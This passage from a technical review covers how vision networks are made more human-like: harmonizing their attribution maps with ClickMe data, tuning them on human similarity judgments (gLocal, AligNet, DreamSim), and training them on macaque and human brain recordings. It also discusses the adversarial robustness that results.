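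A bigger worry is that the human maps and the recorded patches of cortex both favour animal faces. A network trained to rely on animal faces could therefore predict these neurons better without being more like IT cortex in general. An analysis of the concepts behind a harmonized ResNet-50's predictions fits this explanation, because parts of faces, arms and heads dominated. Linsley and colleagues could address this worry for standard networks using Brain-Score's object-selective neurons, but the harmonized networks' reported gains come from the face patches.

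Even there, the harmonized networks explained only 50 to 60% of the variance in the neurons' responses. Linsley and colleagues propose collecting human maps for all of ImageNet, which would provide about six times as many. More maps might help, but the ConvNext results suggest that putting more emphasis on the existing maps can stop improving a network.

### Where adversarial attacks fall

An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed to make a network give the wrong answer. Researchers usually ask how large the change must be. *Adversarial Alignment* also examines where the change falls. If an attack has to distort the features that people use, such as a monkey's face, people may notice it or be misled in the same way, which would make the attack much less useful. This effect on people is inferred from where the attacks fall, and testing it would require an experiment with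 human observers.

Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 networks on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct label. They then used a binary search to find the smallest change that still made the network misclassify the photograph, recorded the size of that change, and correlated its spatial pattern with the photograph's ClickMe map.

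Attacks needed larger changes to fool more accurate standard networks (a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and size). The changes also matched the regions that people consider important less closely (−0.53). For MixNet-L, with an accuracy of 79.0%, the correlation between attacks and human maps was 0.38. For a giant version of EVA, with an accuracy of 89.6%, it was −0.15, which means that attacks mostly altered the background.

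Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any standard network (T(999) = 15.63 against the best standard network, across the 1,000 photographs). The attacks also had to be fairly large. Fooling a harmonized ResNet50 took an average change of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. The team also trained ViT-B16 and three other architectures with the same recipe but without the map term, a control that the first study lacked for the transformer.

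The sizes need checking with stronger attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) warn in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* that PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. In a problem known as gradient masking, a network's gradients no longer point towards the changes that would fool it, so an attack that follows them misses small changes that would have worked. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven networks with a simulated V1 stage from their study because altered or masked gradients kept the attack software from running, and they suspect that earlier reports had overstated these networks' robustness. The warning may apply here too, because the harmonizer alters gradients directly and the PGD attacks ran for only three steps. Linsley and colleagues compared PGD with the slower Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 networks and found similar rankings, but that attack also follows gradients.

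Resembling people doesn't generally make networks robust either. Hoak and colleagues tested 118 networks from Brain-Score with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. Average similarity to neural data explained at most 13% of the differences in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only for the weakest attacks. They did not report on harmonized networks separately, so their survey neither confirms nor refutes the result for those networks.

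### The circularity objection

Harmonization trains a network to have human-like gradient maps, and the ClickMe score measures how human-like they are. The score comes from photographs outside the training set, so the network has learned something general. This could still be narrower than a human visual strategy, because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the pixels. A network might ignore tiny changes to a grassy background, which would make its map look human, and still change its answer if a road replaced the grass.

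The objection also applies to two tests other than the ClickMe score. The Clicktionary test uses other photographs and a different game but compares the same kind of map. The location of adversarial attacks is not fully independent of the training either, because the first step of a PGD attack uses a gradient with respect to the pixels, closely related to the one that the harmonizer trained. High scores on these two tests are therefore close to what the loss requires.

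Another result supports the objection. When Fel and colleagues made maps by tracing attention, a method the loss does not use, the harmonized transformer's maps correlated with ClickMe at 0.38, no better than the standard one's (0.393). By this measure, the harmonizer did not change where attention goes. Fel and colleagues conclude that it changes how the network turns visual information into a decision. In the watermark example, information about the watermark may still reach the later layers, which no longer give it weight. However, tracing attention measures only the amount of information patches exchange, not its content, so the features could have changed without affecting these maps.

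Circularity does not affect the speeded task, which is scored on answers, or the monkey IT recordings, which are compared with the networks' activations. It is a good reason to discount the rise from 28.7% to 72.6% as evidence about strategy in general, but it cannot explain why harmonized networks predict IT neurons better. The preference for faces remains the more serious alternative explanation for that result.

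### Human-like maps without human maps

Other changes to training also make attribution maps more human-like. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a successor study that shares its senior author Thomas Serre with the harmonizer work, kept architecture and data fixed and varied only the objective. A discriminative network learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given an image. A generative one learns $p(x)$, how probable the image itself is. In the type of network they used, a joint energy-based model, the same output scores $f_\theta(x)[y]$ provide both:

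$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_\theta(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f_\theta(x)[y']}},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_{y}e^{f_\theta(x)[y]}}{Z(\theta)}$$

$Z(\theta)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. With $\mathcal L_D$ and $\mathcal L_G$ for the average log-probabilities of the labels and of the images, training maximizes

$$\alpha\,\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_D\|}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_G\|}\,\mathcal L_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_D$$

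The fraction keeps either term from swamping the other, so that $\alpha$ alone controls the mixture, from purely discriminative (0) to purely generative (1).

Agreement with ClickMe was highest at $\alpha=0.3$, although training used no human maps. The maps were diffuse and fragmented at 0, concentrated on parts of the object at 0.3, and became less focused again at higher values. The improvement from 0 to 0.3 is informative, but the poor result at 1 means little because a network trained without labels makes no decision about categories for the maps to explain. The networks were most human-like on the other five benchmarks at higher values, mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, and at 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous images.

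A third approach limits how sharply a network's output can change. *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis by Fel (2024), pairs the harmonizer with training restricted to 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than the input does. The thesis links the robustness of these networks to explanations that agree better with human ones. Adversarial training, which produced the most human-like maps in the surveys, also discourages sharp responses to small input changes.

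These results raise the possibility that part of the harmonizer's effect comes from making gradients smoother and more concentrated, even if the target maps don't come from people. The control networks in *Adversarial Alignment* can't test this because they had no map term. One could test it by harmonizing a network to the central blob, to another network's maps, or to human maps from a different photograph of the same category. If that network predicted IT neurons as well as one harmonized to the correct human maps, the human content of the maps would not be the cause.

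### Training or architecture

Linsley and colleagues infer from the harmonizer's success that the mismatch between the architectures of deep networks and visual cortex is much less of a problem than training routines and data. The first part of the evidence is sound. Convolutional networks and transformers both came closer to IT cortex with a different loss, so their architectures were not what had held them back at that point. Chang Ortega and colleagues also found that changing the objective alone can shift human-likeness on several measures, and Gokce and Schrimpf found that quite different architectures reach similar scores after enough training.

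But none of these experiments measured the effect of a more brain-like architecture, so they cannot show which of the two factors has the larger effect. Architecture could account for much of the 40 to 50% of neural variance still unexplained. It also seems to affect how well harmonization works, since at a weight of 2, ConvNext reached 73.3% agreement with human maps and ResNet50 only 45.0%.

There is even less evidence about the effect of data. Harmonized networks learned from the same photographs as standard ones. They also received additional information about some of the photographs, which changed the training objective. The survey of TIMM networks does not favour either factor.

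By 2025, Linsley and colleagues were making a more cautious claim. They treat harmonization as proof that deep networks can still be good models of vision, and consider finding learning principles more important than collecting more human maps. They expect that training on data closer to an infant's experience could produce some brain-like computations without special architecture. But they find it hard to imagine that neural noise, or the orderly layout of neurons across the cortex, would appear without being built in. To compare the effects of architecture and harmonization directly, researchers would have to train ordinary and brain-like architectures, for instance without and with feedback connections, each with and without the harmonizer, and test all four combinations on the same neurons.

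## Human similarity judgments as a diagnosis and as a training signal

The harmonizer changes how a network's output depends on the pixels, while human similarity judgments indicate which images should lie close together in the network's representation and which far apart. Researchers have used these judgments to find out how standard networks arrange images differently from people, and to train networks to arrange them more as people do.

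### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three images and picks the one that is least like the other two. Researchers can read the same kind of choice off a network. They take its representations $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ of the three images and compute the cosine similarity of each pair:

$$\cos(x_i,x_j)=\frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The pair with the highest cosine counts as the network's most similar pair, and the remaining image is its odd one out.

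Suppose a network describes each image with two numbers, one for how green the picture is and one for how clearly it shows an animal:

$$\text{lizard}=(2,\,1),\qquad \text{leaf}=(2,\,0),\qquad \text{dog}=(0,\,1)$$

The cosine is 0.89 for the lizard and the leaf, 0.45 for the lizard and the dog, and 0 for the leaf and the dog. The network's odd one out is therefore the dog, whereas most people would presumably pick the leaf. The network represents the lizard and the dog as animals, but greenness affects the cosine more.

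The main collection of human choices is THINGS, which covers 1,854 kinds of object with one photograph each. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million of these choices, made by 5,301 people. Some triplets have an obvious answer (cat, dog, candelabra), but others divide people (knife, table, candelabra), so no network can match every choice. From 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets, the makers of THINGS estimated that the best possible predictor would be right 67.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because the objects in each triplet come from random categories, the judgments are mostly coarse-grained.

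### Objective and data matter more than size

Across the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, agreement with human similarity judgments had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.099). The triplet format does not explain this, because accuracy predicted performance very well on a triplet task where the broad categories of another image collection determined the right answer. More accurate networks are better at grouping images by given categories, but they are no closer to how people judge similarity.

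To look for causes, the team compared networks that differed in only one respect. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives varied substantially in their agreement with people. Networks with different architectures but the same objective agreed with people about equally, even though their ImageNet accuracies were far apart, and the number of parameters made no difference. Contrastive training pulls the representations of two versions of one image together and pushes those of different images apart. Among self-supervised networks, it gave better agreement than methods that only pull representations together, although the contrastive networks were less accurate on ImageNet.

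Training data mattered too. Networks trained on captioned images generally agreed better with people than networks trained on ImageNet. So did a classifier trained on JFT-3B, a private collection of about three billion images, which suggests that captions are not essential. More data seems to stop helping at some point, since caption-trained networks agreed with people about equally well whether they had learned from 400 million or 6.6 billion images. Networks trained on EcoSet, whose makers chose its categories to suit human experience, agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did, so a more natural selection of images is not enough.

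This result is clearer than the TIMM survey's result on predicting IT neurons, because several of these comparisons changed only the objective.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, suggest why networks trained with the usual objectives represent similarity differently from people. To classify ImageNet photographs, a network has to separate 1,000 categories, but the loss doesn't require tabby cats to lie closer to other cats than to raccoons. With contrastive losses, too, once a cluster of images is far enough from all the others, moving it elsewhere hardly changes the loss. The arrangement of distant categories then depends on visual likeness and on the tendencies the network starts with, perhaps including its random initial weights.

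### Present in the representation but given little weight

If we multiply the animal coordinate in the example by four, the lizard moves to (2, 4) and the dog to (0, 4), while the leaf stays at (2, 0). The cosine between lizard and dog rises from 0.45 to 0.89, and the cosine between lizard and leaf falls from 0.89 to 0.45. The leaf becomes the odd one out, even though the change added no information about the images.

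*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) describes an early version of this idea. It keeps a network's features as they are and learns only one weight per feature, so as to reproduce human similarity ratings. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues instead learn a full matrix $W$, which can mix features as well as stretch them. For a triplet $i,j,k$, they model the probability that a person finds $a$ and $b$ the most similar pair as

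$$p(\{a,b\})=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}},\qquad S_{ij}=(Wx_i)^\top (Wx_j)$$

and choose the $W$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, with a penalty on large entries. In the example, $S$ for the lizard and the dog rises from 1 to 16, and the probability of the human choice from about 5% to nearly 100%.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues report that such a matrix raised one CLIP version's agreement with human judgments from 46.7% to 60.1% on objects not used to fit it. This increase took the model from two-fifths to four-fifths of the way between guessing and the ceiling. The matrices also improved agreement on two other datasets, for which people had arranged photographs on a screen by similarity.

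$W$ is applied to the finished representation, so it can only recover information that is already there and that a weighted sum can extract. Much of the disagreement between these networks and people is therefore about how much each property counts rather than which properties the network represents. A matrix for CLIP has about 590,000 free entries (768 × 768), so a good fit would mean little without the test on new objects.

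The matrix does not recover everything. Caption-trained networks and the JFT classifier all reached between 60% and 61.5%, while a statistical model of the human choices reached about 64%. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues sorted the triplets by the property that decided them and found that networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, especially if trained only on ImageNet. The networks may lack the information needed for these harder cases, or they may contain it in a form that only a non-linear transformation, which the team did not try, could extract.

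### The dimensions behind people's and a network's choices

An agreement score measures how often two sets of choices match, but it can't identify the properties that those choices are based on. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, looked for these properties by putting VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, through the same experiment as people. They drew 20 million triplets from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, 13 of each, and derived the network's choices from its second-to-last layer. They had 4.7 million choices from people.

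They then applied the same procedure to both sets of choices. It gives each image a list of weights, one per dimension, and adjusts them until the images that people, or the network, tend to pair have similar lists. Two constraints make the weights easier to interpret. Most weights are close to zero, since a few properties are usually enough to describe an object. No weight is negative, so one dimension can't cancel another, and a high weight always marks something that makes images alike.

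The procedure found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16, which explained a similar share of the variance in similarity between images (83% and 84%). Two experts then rated each dimension as semantic (such as food or technology), visual (such as round, green or stringy), a mixture (such as "green and organic"), or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated in VGG-16. Four other networks had the same bias as VGG-16. Only two experts rated the dimensions, but a check with a language-based measure of meaning gave a similar pattern.

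Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the labels given to the network's dimensions were accurate. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the dimensions, which let them score any new image on each dimension. Heatmaps showed that the parts of an image that drove its score on a dimension matched that dimension's label. They also used an image generator to produce images that scored as high as possible on one dimension, and these matched the label too.

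A direct comparison, however, showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and lacked the consistency expected if each stood for a single property. The tests on images could easily miss this because they focus on whatever drives a dimension most strongly. For example, a dimension might respond strongly to most mammals, weakly to furry rugs and not at all to fish. Its highest-scoring images would all show animals and its heatmaps would highlight them, but "animal" would be the wrong label.

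A network whose similarities depend mostly on what objects look like can still represent semantic properties, such as what an object is for. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used linear regression to predict the most important human dimensions from networks' representations, and for most networks it explained more than 70% of the variance. VGG-16 dates from 2014 and was trained only on ImageNet, so networks trained on broader data may have a weaker visual bias.

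### Changing the global arrangement and keeping the neighbours

Applying the matrix $W$ that maximizes agreement with people damages the representation, so it is not a sufficient fix even if weighting is the main problem. For the same version of CLIP, average accuracy after learning from five examples per category fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. Only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. Choices between random objects seldom depend on the difference between two breeds of dog, so a $W$ fitted to those choices can discard it.

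Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed gLocal, which adds two terms to the fitting:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{global}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\,\Big\|W-\Big(\tfrac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}W_{jj}\Big)I\Big\|_F^2$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{global}}$ is the negative log-probability of the human choices, as before, and $b$ is a constant shift. The last term pulls $W$ toward a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which would resize the representation without changing any cosine. The local term compares each image's neighbours before and after the transformation:

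$$\mathcal L_{\text{local}}=-\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma^{*}_{ij}\,\log\sigma^{\dagger}_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, and $\sigma^{*}_{ij}$ and $\sigma^{\dagger}_{ij}$ are the original and the transformed cosines, divided by a constant called the temperature and turned into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with three others. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.02%. The local term would barely change if the third image's cosine fell to −0.3. It therefore preserves an image's similarities to its close neighbours while allowing the global term to move distant images.

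With gLocal, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people was almost the same as without the extra terms (60.05% against 60.13%). Five-example accuracy rose to 69.9%, above the original network's. Anomaly detection, which flags images that don't belong to a category by their distance from known members, improved from 90.2% to 95.2%.

The benefits were largest for tasks that depend on how categories relate. In Entity-13, one such task, a classifier learns broad classes from some of their subcategories and must recognize others it has never seen. CLIP's accuracy on it rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the most fine-grained tasks, the two versions of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, got slightly worse. One of them fell from 79.0% to 78.5% on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. ImageNet-trained networks gained little outside Entity-13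 and a similar test. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks do not represent the concepts people use to organize objects, in which case a matrix could not amplify those concepts.

The team also fitted gLocal to false choices, in which the odd one out was always an object that people had not picked. The transformation then changed nothing or did serious harm, so the triplet format alone does not produce the gains. A stronger control would use labels from a dictionary's hierarchy of categories, which are sensible but are not similarity judgments. If those labels worked as well, the benefit would come from having a hierarchy rather than from the human judgments.

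A gLocal network is the original network plus one matrix, and every neuron, feature and circuit before the matrix is identical. This makes the comparison between the two networks unusually clean. It also means that agreement with people can increase greatly without any change in the computations that produce the representation.

### AligNet

Changing the network itself takes more data than 1,854 photographs. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025) produces the additional data by training a network to imitate human choices and using it to label new images.

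The imitator, or teacher, starts as the image half of SigLIP, a network trained on images with captions. The researchers fit a matrix to its representations much as in gLocal, keeping the penalty that pulls the matrix toward the identity but dropping the local term. They also train the teacher to match probabilities instead of single choices, using a statistical model of the THINGS data to estimate how likely people are to make each choice in a triplet. The teacher matches 61.7% of human choices on a test set whose ceiling is 66.7%.

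Next, the teacher processes the ImageNet training photographs, and a clustering algorithm groups the resulting representations. Each new triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another. Its label is the teacher's three pairwise similarities, converted to probabilities $q$. This method can produce as many triplets as training requires.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune other networks, the students, on the labelled triplets. With $r$ for the student's probabilities, $B$ for the number of triplets in a batch and $c$ for the three pairs in a triplet, they minimize

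$$\frac1B\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{3} q_{s,c}\,\log\frac{q_{s,c}}{r_{s,c}}+\lambda\,\|\theta^{*}-\theta\|_2^2$$

The first part is zero when student and teacher assign the same probabilities. The second keeps the student's weights $\theta$ near their pretrained values $\theta^{*}$ to preserve fine distinctions the network already makes.

To test the students, the researchers collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Its coarse-grained triplets mix broad categories, and its fine-grained ones stay within a single category. Its class-boundary triplets test whether an observer notices that one image belongs to a different category from the other two.

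| Triplets | Agreement before | Agreement after | One person with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine-grained | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The coarse-grained triplets brought the largest gains. An ordinary classifier, ViT-B, had started at 36.1%, barely above guessing. That all students then exceeded the human figure is less strange than it looks. The researchers score a network against the majority's choice, and a network that predicts the majority avoids the idiosyncrasies of any one person. On fine-grained triplets, the best network, the self-supervised DINO, did not improve at all, and the others caught up with it or came close. Standard classifiers already handled class boundaries well. (The results for the largest of them don't add up, since the paper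 gives 93.67% before and 93.24% after and counts this as a gain.)

The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. A student was uncertain about a triplet when its three similarities were nearly equal, and people tended to take longer over such triplets. For coarse-grained triplets, the rank correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before the tuning and about 0.5 after. Large multimodal models don't automatically have the human arrangement either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also takes images, scored about as well as the better untuned vision networks.

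Human-like similarities helped with other tasks. Given one labelled example per category, the networks improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet breeds rose by a factor of 2.7. All the networks did better on the BREEDS benchmarks, which include Entity-13. On ImageNet-A, natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

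The human judgments may not account for all of the gains in accuracy. Students also learn from a large caption-trained network, and copying such a network can by itself improve a weaker one. A suitable control is a student that learns from the same teacher before the teacher is fitted to human choices. The researchers compared an AligNet student with an unaligned ablation (a version without part of the method) on triplets where the two disagreed, and every participant agreed with the AligNet student more often. This is good evidence that alignment made the representation more human-like. Attributing the accuracy gains to the human data would require the same comparison on the classification tasks.

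### Which distances shrink and which grow

Before AligNet tuning, the ViT-B classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits, with which they share colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, lizards were close to other animals and further from plants. Across ImageNet, images from the same basic category, such as dogs, tended to move closer together. Images from different basic categories within one broad group, such as animals, moved somewhat closer, and images from different broad groups moved apart.

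gLocal has a similar effect, with sensible exceptions such as food and drink, which are separate categories but move closer together. An analysis of principal components, the directions in which representations vary most, locates the change more precisely. In CLIP's ten largest components, the gLocal representation resembles the one fitted to human choices alone. In the other 758, it is closer to the original. Large components mostly reflect where broad groups lie, so the transformation moves whole groups while their members keep roughly the same neighbours.

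*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* treats these changes as evidence that a hierarchy of categories can emerge in a network with no built-in hierarchical structure and no explicit training on the hierarchy. The students never saw the WordNet categories that the researchers used to measure the distances, but the training signal already contained much of the hierarchy. Broad semantic clusters determined which images appeared together, and the teacher's labels reflected human choices that depend mostly on such groups. It is therefore more accurate to say that the students learned the hierarchy from examples of similarity. Networks that had arranged images very differently before the tuning also resembled each other afterwards, as one would expect of students with a common teacher, whether or not the teacher resembles people.

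### Judgments about near-identical images

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, collected a different kind of judgment. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce three pictures from the same prompt, for example three images of one kind of flower. The pictures share a category but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or the number of objects. People chose which of two pictures looked more like the third. The researchers started with 100,000 triplets and discarded those on which participants disagreed. After ten rounds, they kept the 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, also supplied the judgments used to align the copy of DINOv2 whose features Colin and colleagues tested for human interpretability.

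Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the distances (1 minus the cosine) from the reference picture to the two candidates, and let $\bar y$ be 1 if people chose the second candidate and −1 if they chose the first. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\max\big(0,\ 0.05-\bar y\,(d_0-d_1)\big)$$

Suppose people chose the second candidate, and the network's distances to the first and second are 0.30 and 0.28. These distances already match people's choice, but the margin is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. The loss reaches zero once the chosen picture is closer by 0.05. Fu and colleagues applied this loss through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, here about 0.67% of each network's parameters. This worked better than adjusting all the weights.

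DreamSim combines the representations of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Tuning raised its agreement with people from 90.8% to 96.2%. These figures aren't comparable with those for THINGS, where a perfect predictor would reach only 67%, because NIGHTS leaves out every triplet that divided people. The judgments seem reliable, since networks that agreed with them also did well on a second experiment, in which people saw pairs of pictures for half a second each and reported whether they were the same.

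Covering the main object with noise changed DreamSim's choices more than covering the background did. DreamSim also depended more on objects, and less on surroundings such as sky or road, than other networks did. Harmonized networks also came to rely less on backgrounds, but their training data marked the important regions directly, whereas DreamSim's training set, NIGHTS, has only one judgment per triplet.

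Unlike AligNet, DreamSim became more sensitive to colour than the untuned networks, and tuning on NIGHTS lowered agreement with people on THINGS. People attend to appearance when the pictures all show the same kind of thing and to meaning when they show different things. A network with one fixed set of similarities can't easily do both, so one aligned network can become "more human-like" by giving visual properties more weight and another by giving them less.

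### Where alignment hurts

In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned several networks on NIGHTS and tested them on tasks that have little to do with similarity. Tuning helped the networks with counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, outlining objects in 16 of 20, and estimating depth in 27 of 36. They also got better at finding the same item of clothing in another photograph, and DINO's success rate on the first attempt rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. DINOv2 did worse on some of the outlining benchmarks, but its pretraining had included images from them, so almost any further tuning might have had that effect.

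Classification of natural photographs got worse, which is consistent with the lower ImageNet accuracy of the aligned copy of DINOv2. One explanation is that NIGHTS teaches a network to group pictures that share pose, colour and layout, while fine-grained classification often requires it to separate pictures that look alike. The synthetic images are a less likely cause, because one of the tuned networks, SynCLR, had already learned from generated images. Sundaram and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the judgments. Tuning for too many steps may also do harm.

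Alignment with THINGS can also hurt performance. When Sundaram and colleagues replaced NIGHTS with the same number of THINGS triplets, counting and clothing retrieval got worse. gLocal and AligNet benefited from the same human choices, but their experiments differ in two ways. First, both methods have terms that preserve the original representation, and in the gLocal study, the matrix trained without such a term also did great damage. Second, the tasks were different, and knowing that a shirt is more like a shoe than like a lizard helps with classification from a few examples but not with finding one particular shirt.

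These substitutions also partly provide the missing control for NIGHTS-tuned networks. Besides THINGS, Sundaram and colleagues tried triplets built from ImageNet categories, which need no similarity judgments, and triplets of distorted image patches with human judgments. Neither made much difference to counting or retrieval, so extra training on triplets does not by itself explain the gains from NIGHTS. But each substitute changed both the images and the labels. Many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects, which could help a network count even if the labels came from a simple image statistic.

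## Training networks on brain recordings

Recordings from visual cortex capture responses that come before the reports people give in importance maps and similarity judgments, and they can constrain individual layers of a network. Harmonized networks became better at predicting the responses of IT neurons without being trained on neural data, but researchers can also include neural data in the loss.

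### How recordings enter the loss

One way is to make a network's similarity structure match that of recorded neurons. A 2019 experiment did this with neurons in V1 of mice, and Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness*, set out its loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{net}}_{ij}-\operatorname{arctanh}S^{\text{target}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

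$S^{\text{target}}_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the neurons' responses to images $i$ and $j$. $S^{\text{net}}_{ij}$ is the corresponding similarity in the network, averaged over several layers with learned weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so an error of the same size adds a larger penalty there. For example, the penalty is 0.30 when the similarity is 0.5 in the neurons and 0.8 in the network, but only 0.10 when the two values are 0.1 and 0.4.

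Another way is to have the network predict the recordings. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, attached a second output to one of the earlier layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network. This output predicts how many spikes each recorded neuron fires in response to an image, so the layers below it have to serve both object recognition and neural prediction. The combined loss is

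$$\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}}+\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}}+\log\sigma_c+\log\sigma_n$$

Training adjusts $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ along with the network's weights. A large $\sigma$ reduces the influence of its task, and the logarithms penalize large values so that $\sigma$ does not grow indefinitely.

A similarity loss applies to the whole representation, so everything the layer encodes about the images affects how well it matches the recordings. With an added output that predicts the neurons, the layer only has to contain the information needed for that prediction and can hold any amount of other information.

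Recordings are noisy and cover few images, so both the mouse and the monkey experiments used a separate network, trained to predict the neurons' responses, to generate the training targets. This provides targets for any image, but the final network then learns from a model of the neurons, and that model is a convolutional network with its own biases.

### Macaque IT cortex and human behaviour

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. They used recordings from three animals for training and from the other three for testing. They started with CORnet-S, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, whose stages correspond to areas of visual cortex. They fine-tuned all of its weights to make its IT stage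 more similar to the recordings while preserving its ability to recognize objects.

They measured the similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product between the network's representations of images $i$ and $j$ after subtracting the average representation, and let $M_{ij}$ be the same for the neurons. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}M_{ij}^2}}$$

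which is 1 when one table of dot products is a positive multiple of the other.

Networks that resembled IT cortex more closely agreed better with human behaviour in object recognition, though this is only a correlation across networks. Alignment with IT made the networks harder to fool with adversarial attacks. The gain in IT similarity held for new animals and new images, so the networks had learned more than the peculiarities of the recordings they were trained on.

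The result may also depend on the pictures the monkeys saw, which were computer-generated images of single objects from 10 categories. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) suspect that such uniform pictures evoked more consistent neural responses and so strengthened the effect.

Even a perfect copy of IT cortex might not be as robust as a person. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reports that neurons in the primate visual system are about as sensitive to small, targeted image changes as adversarially trained networks are. If so, people must resist such changes partly because of how the rest of the brain uses these neurons.

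### Joint training with macaque V1

Safarani and colleagues used recordings from 458 V1 neurons in two macaques as the animals viewed about 24,000 grey photographs for 120 milliseconds each. The network learned to classify small grey photographs from 200 categories and never saw a distorted image in training. Training it jointly to classify images and match predicted neural responses improved its accuracy on nine of 14 kinds of distortion. The gains were mainly for noise, blur and digital distortions, with none for weather effects such as fog. When Safarani and colleagues assigned the predicted responses to the wrong images, the benefit disappeared.

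They also trained an "oracle" network on images with the distortions and fitted an output on top of it to predict the V1 recordings. A new network trained on these predictions, using only clean images, became nearly as robust as the oracle in most cases. Both sets of targets approximate the responses of the same neurons, so some of the robustness a network gains can come from the model that generates its targets.

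To see what had changed inside the network, the team searched for images that reproduced a layer's response to a noisy photograph while using only a limited amount of contrast. This limit concentrates the contrast where the layer is most sensitive. Images reconstructed from the jointly trained network emphasized edges and object boundaries, while those from the standard network contained more of the background noise. On 70 clean photographs, the jointly trained network's reconstructions also had more contrast than the standard network's or the oracle's in regions that a model of human gaze marked as salient. Safarani and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and that the focus on salient regions may not be what makes the network robust.

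### Guidance from human fMRI

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It is much coarser than electrode recordings, but it covers the whole visual system of a living person. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied convolutional networks that were each trained to classify ImageNet images while their second-to-last layer learned to match fMRI responses from one of seven visual areas.

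Networks guided by higher visual areas were more robust to adversarial attacks. Those guided by the temporal-occipital area (TO), the highest of the seven, were the most robust, and those guided by V1 gained less robustness. Guidance by random noise or by responses to the wrong images did not produce these gains.

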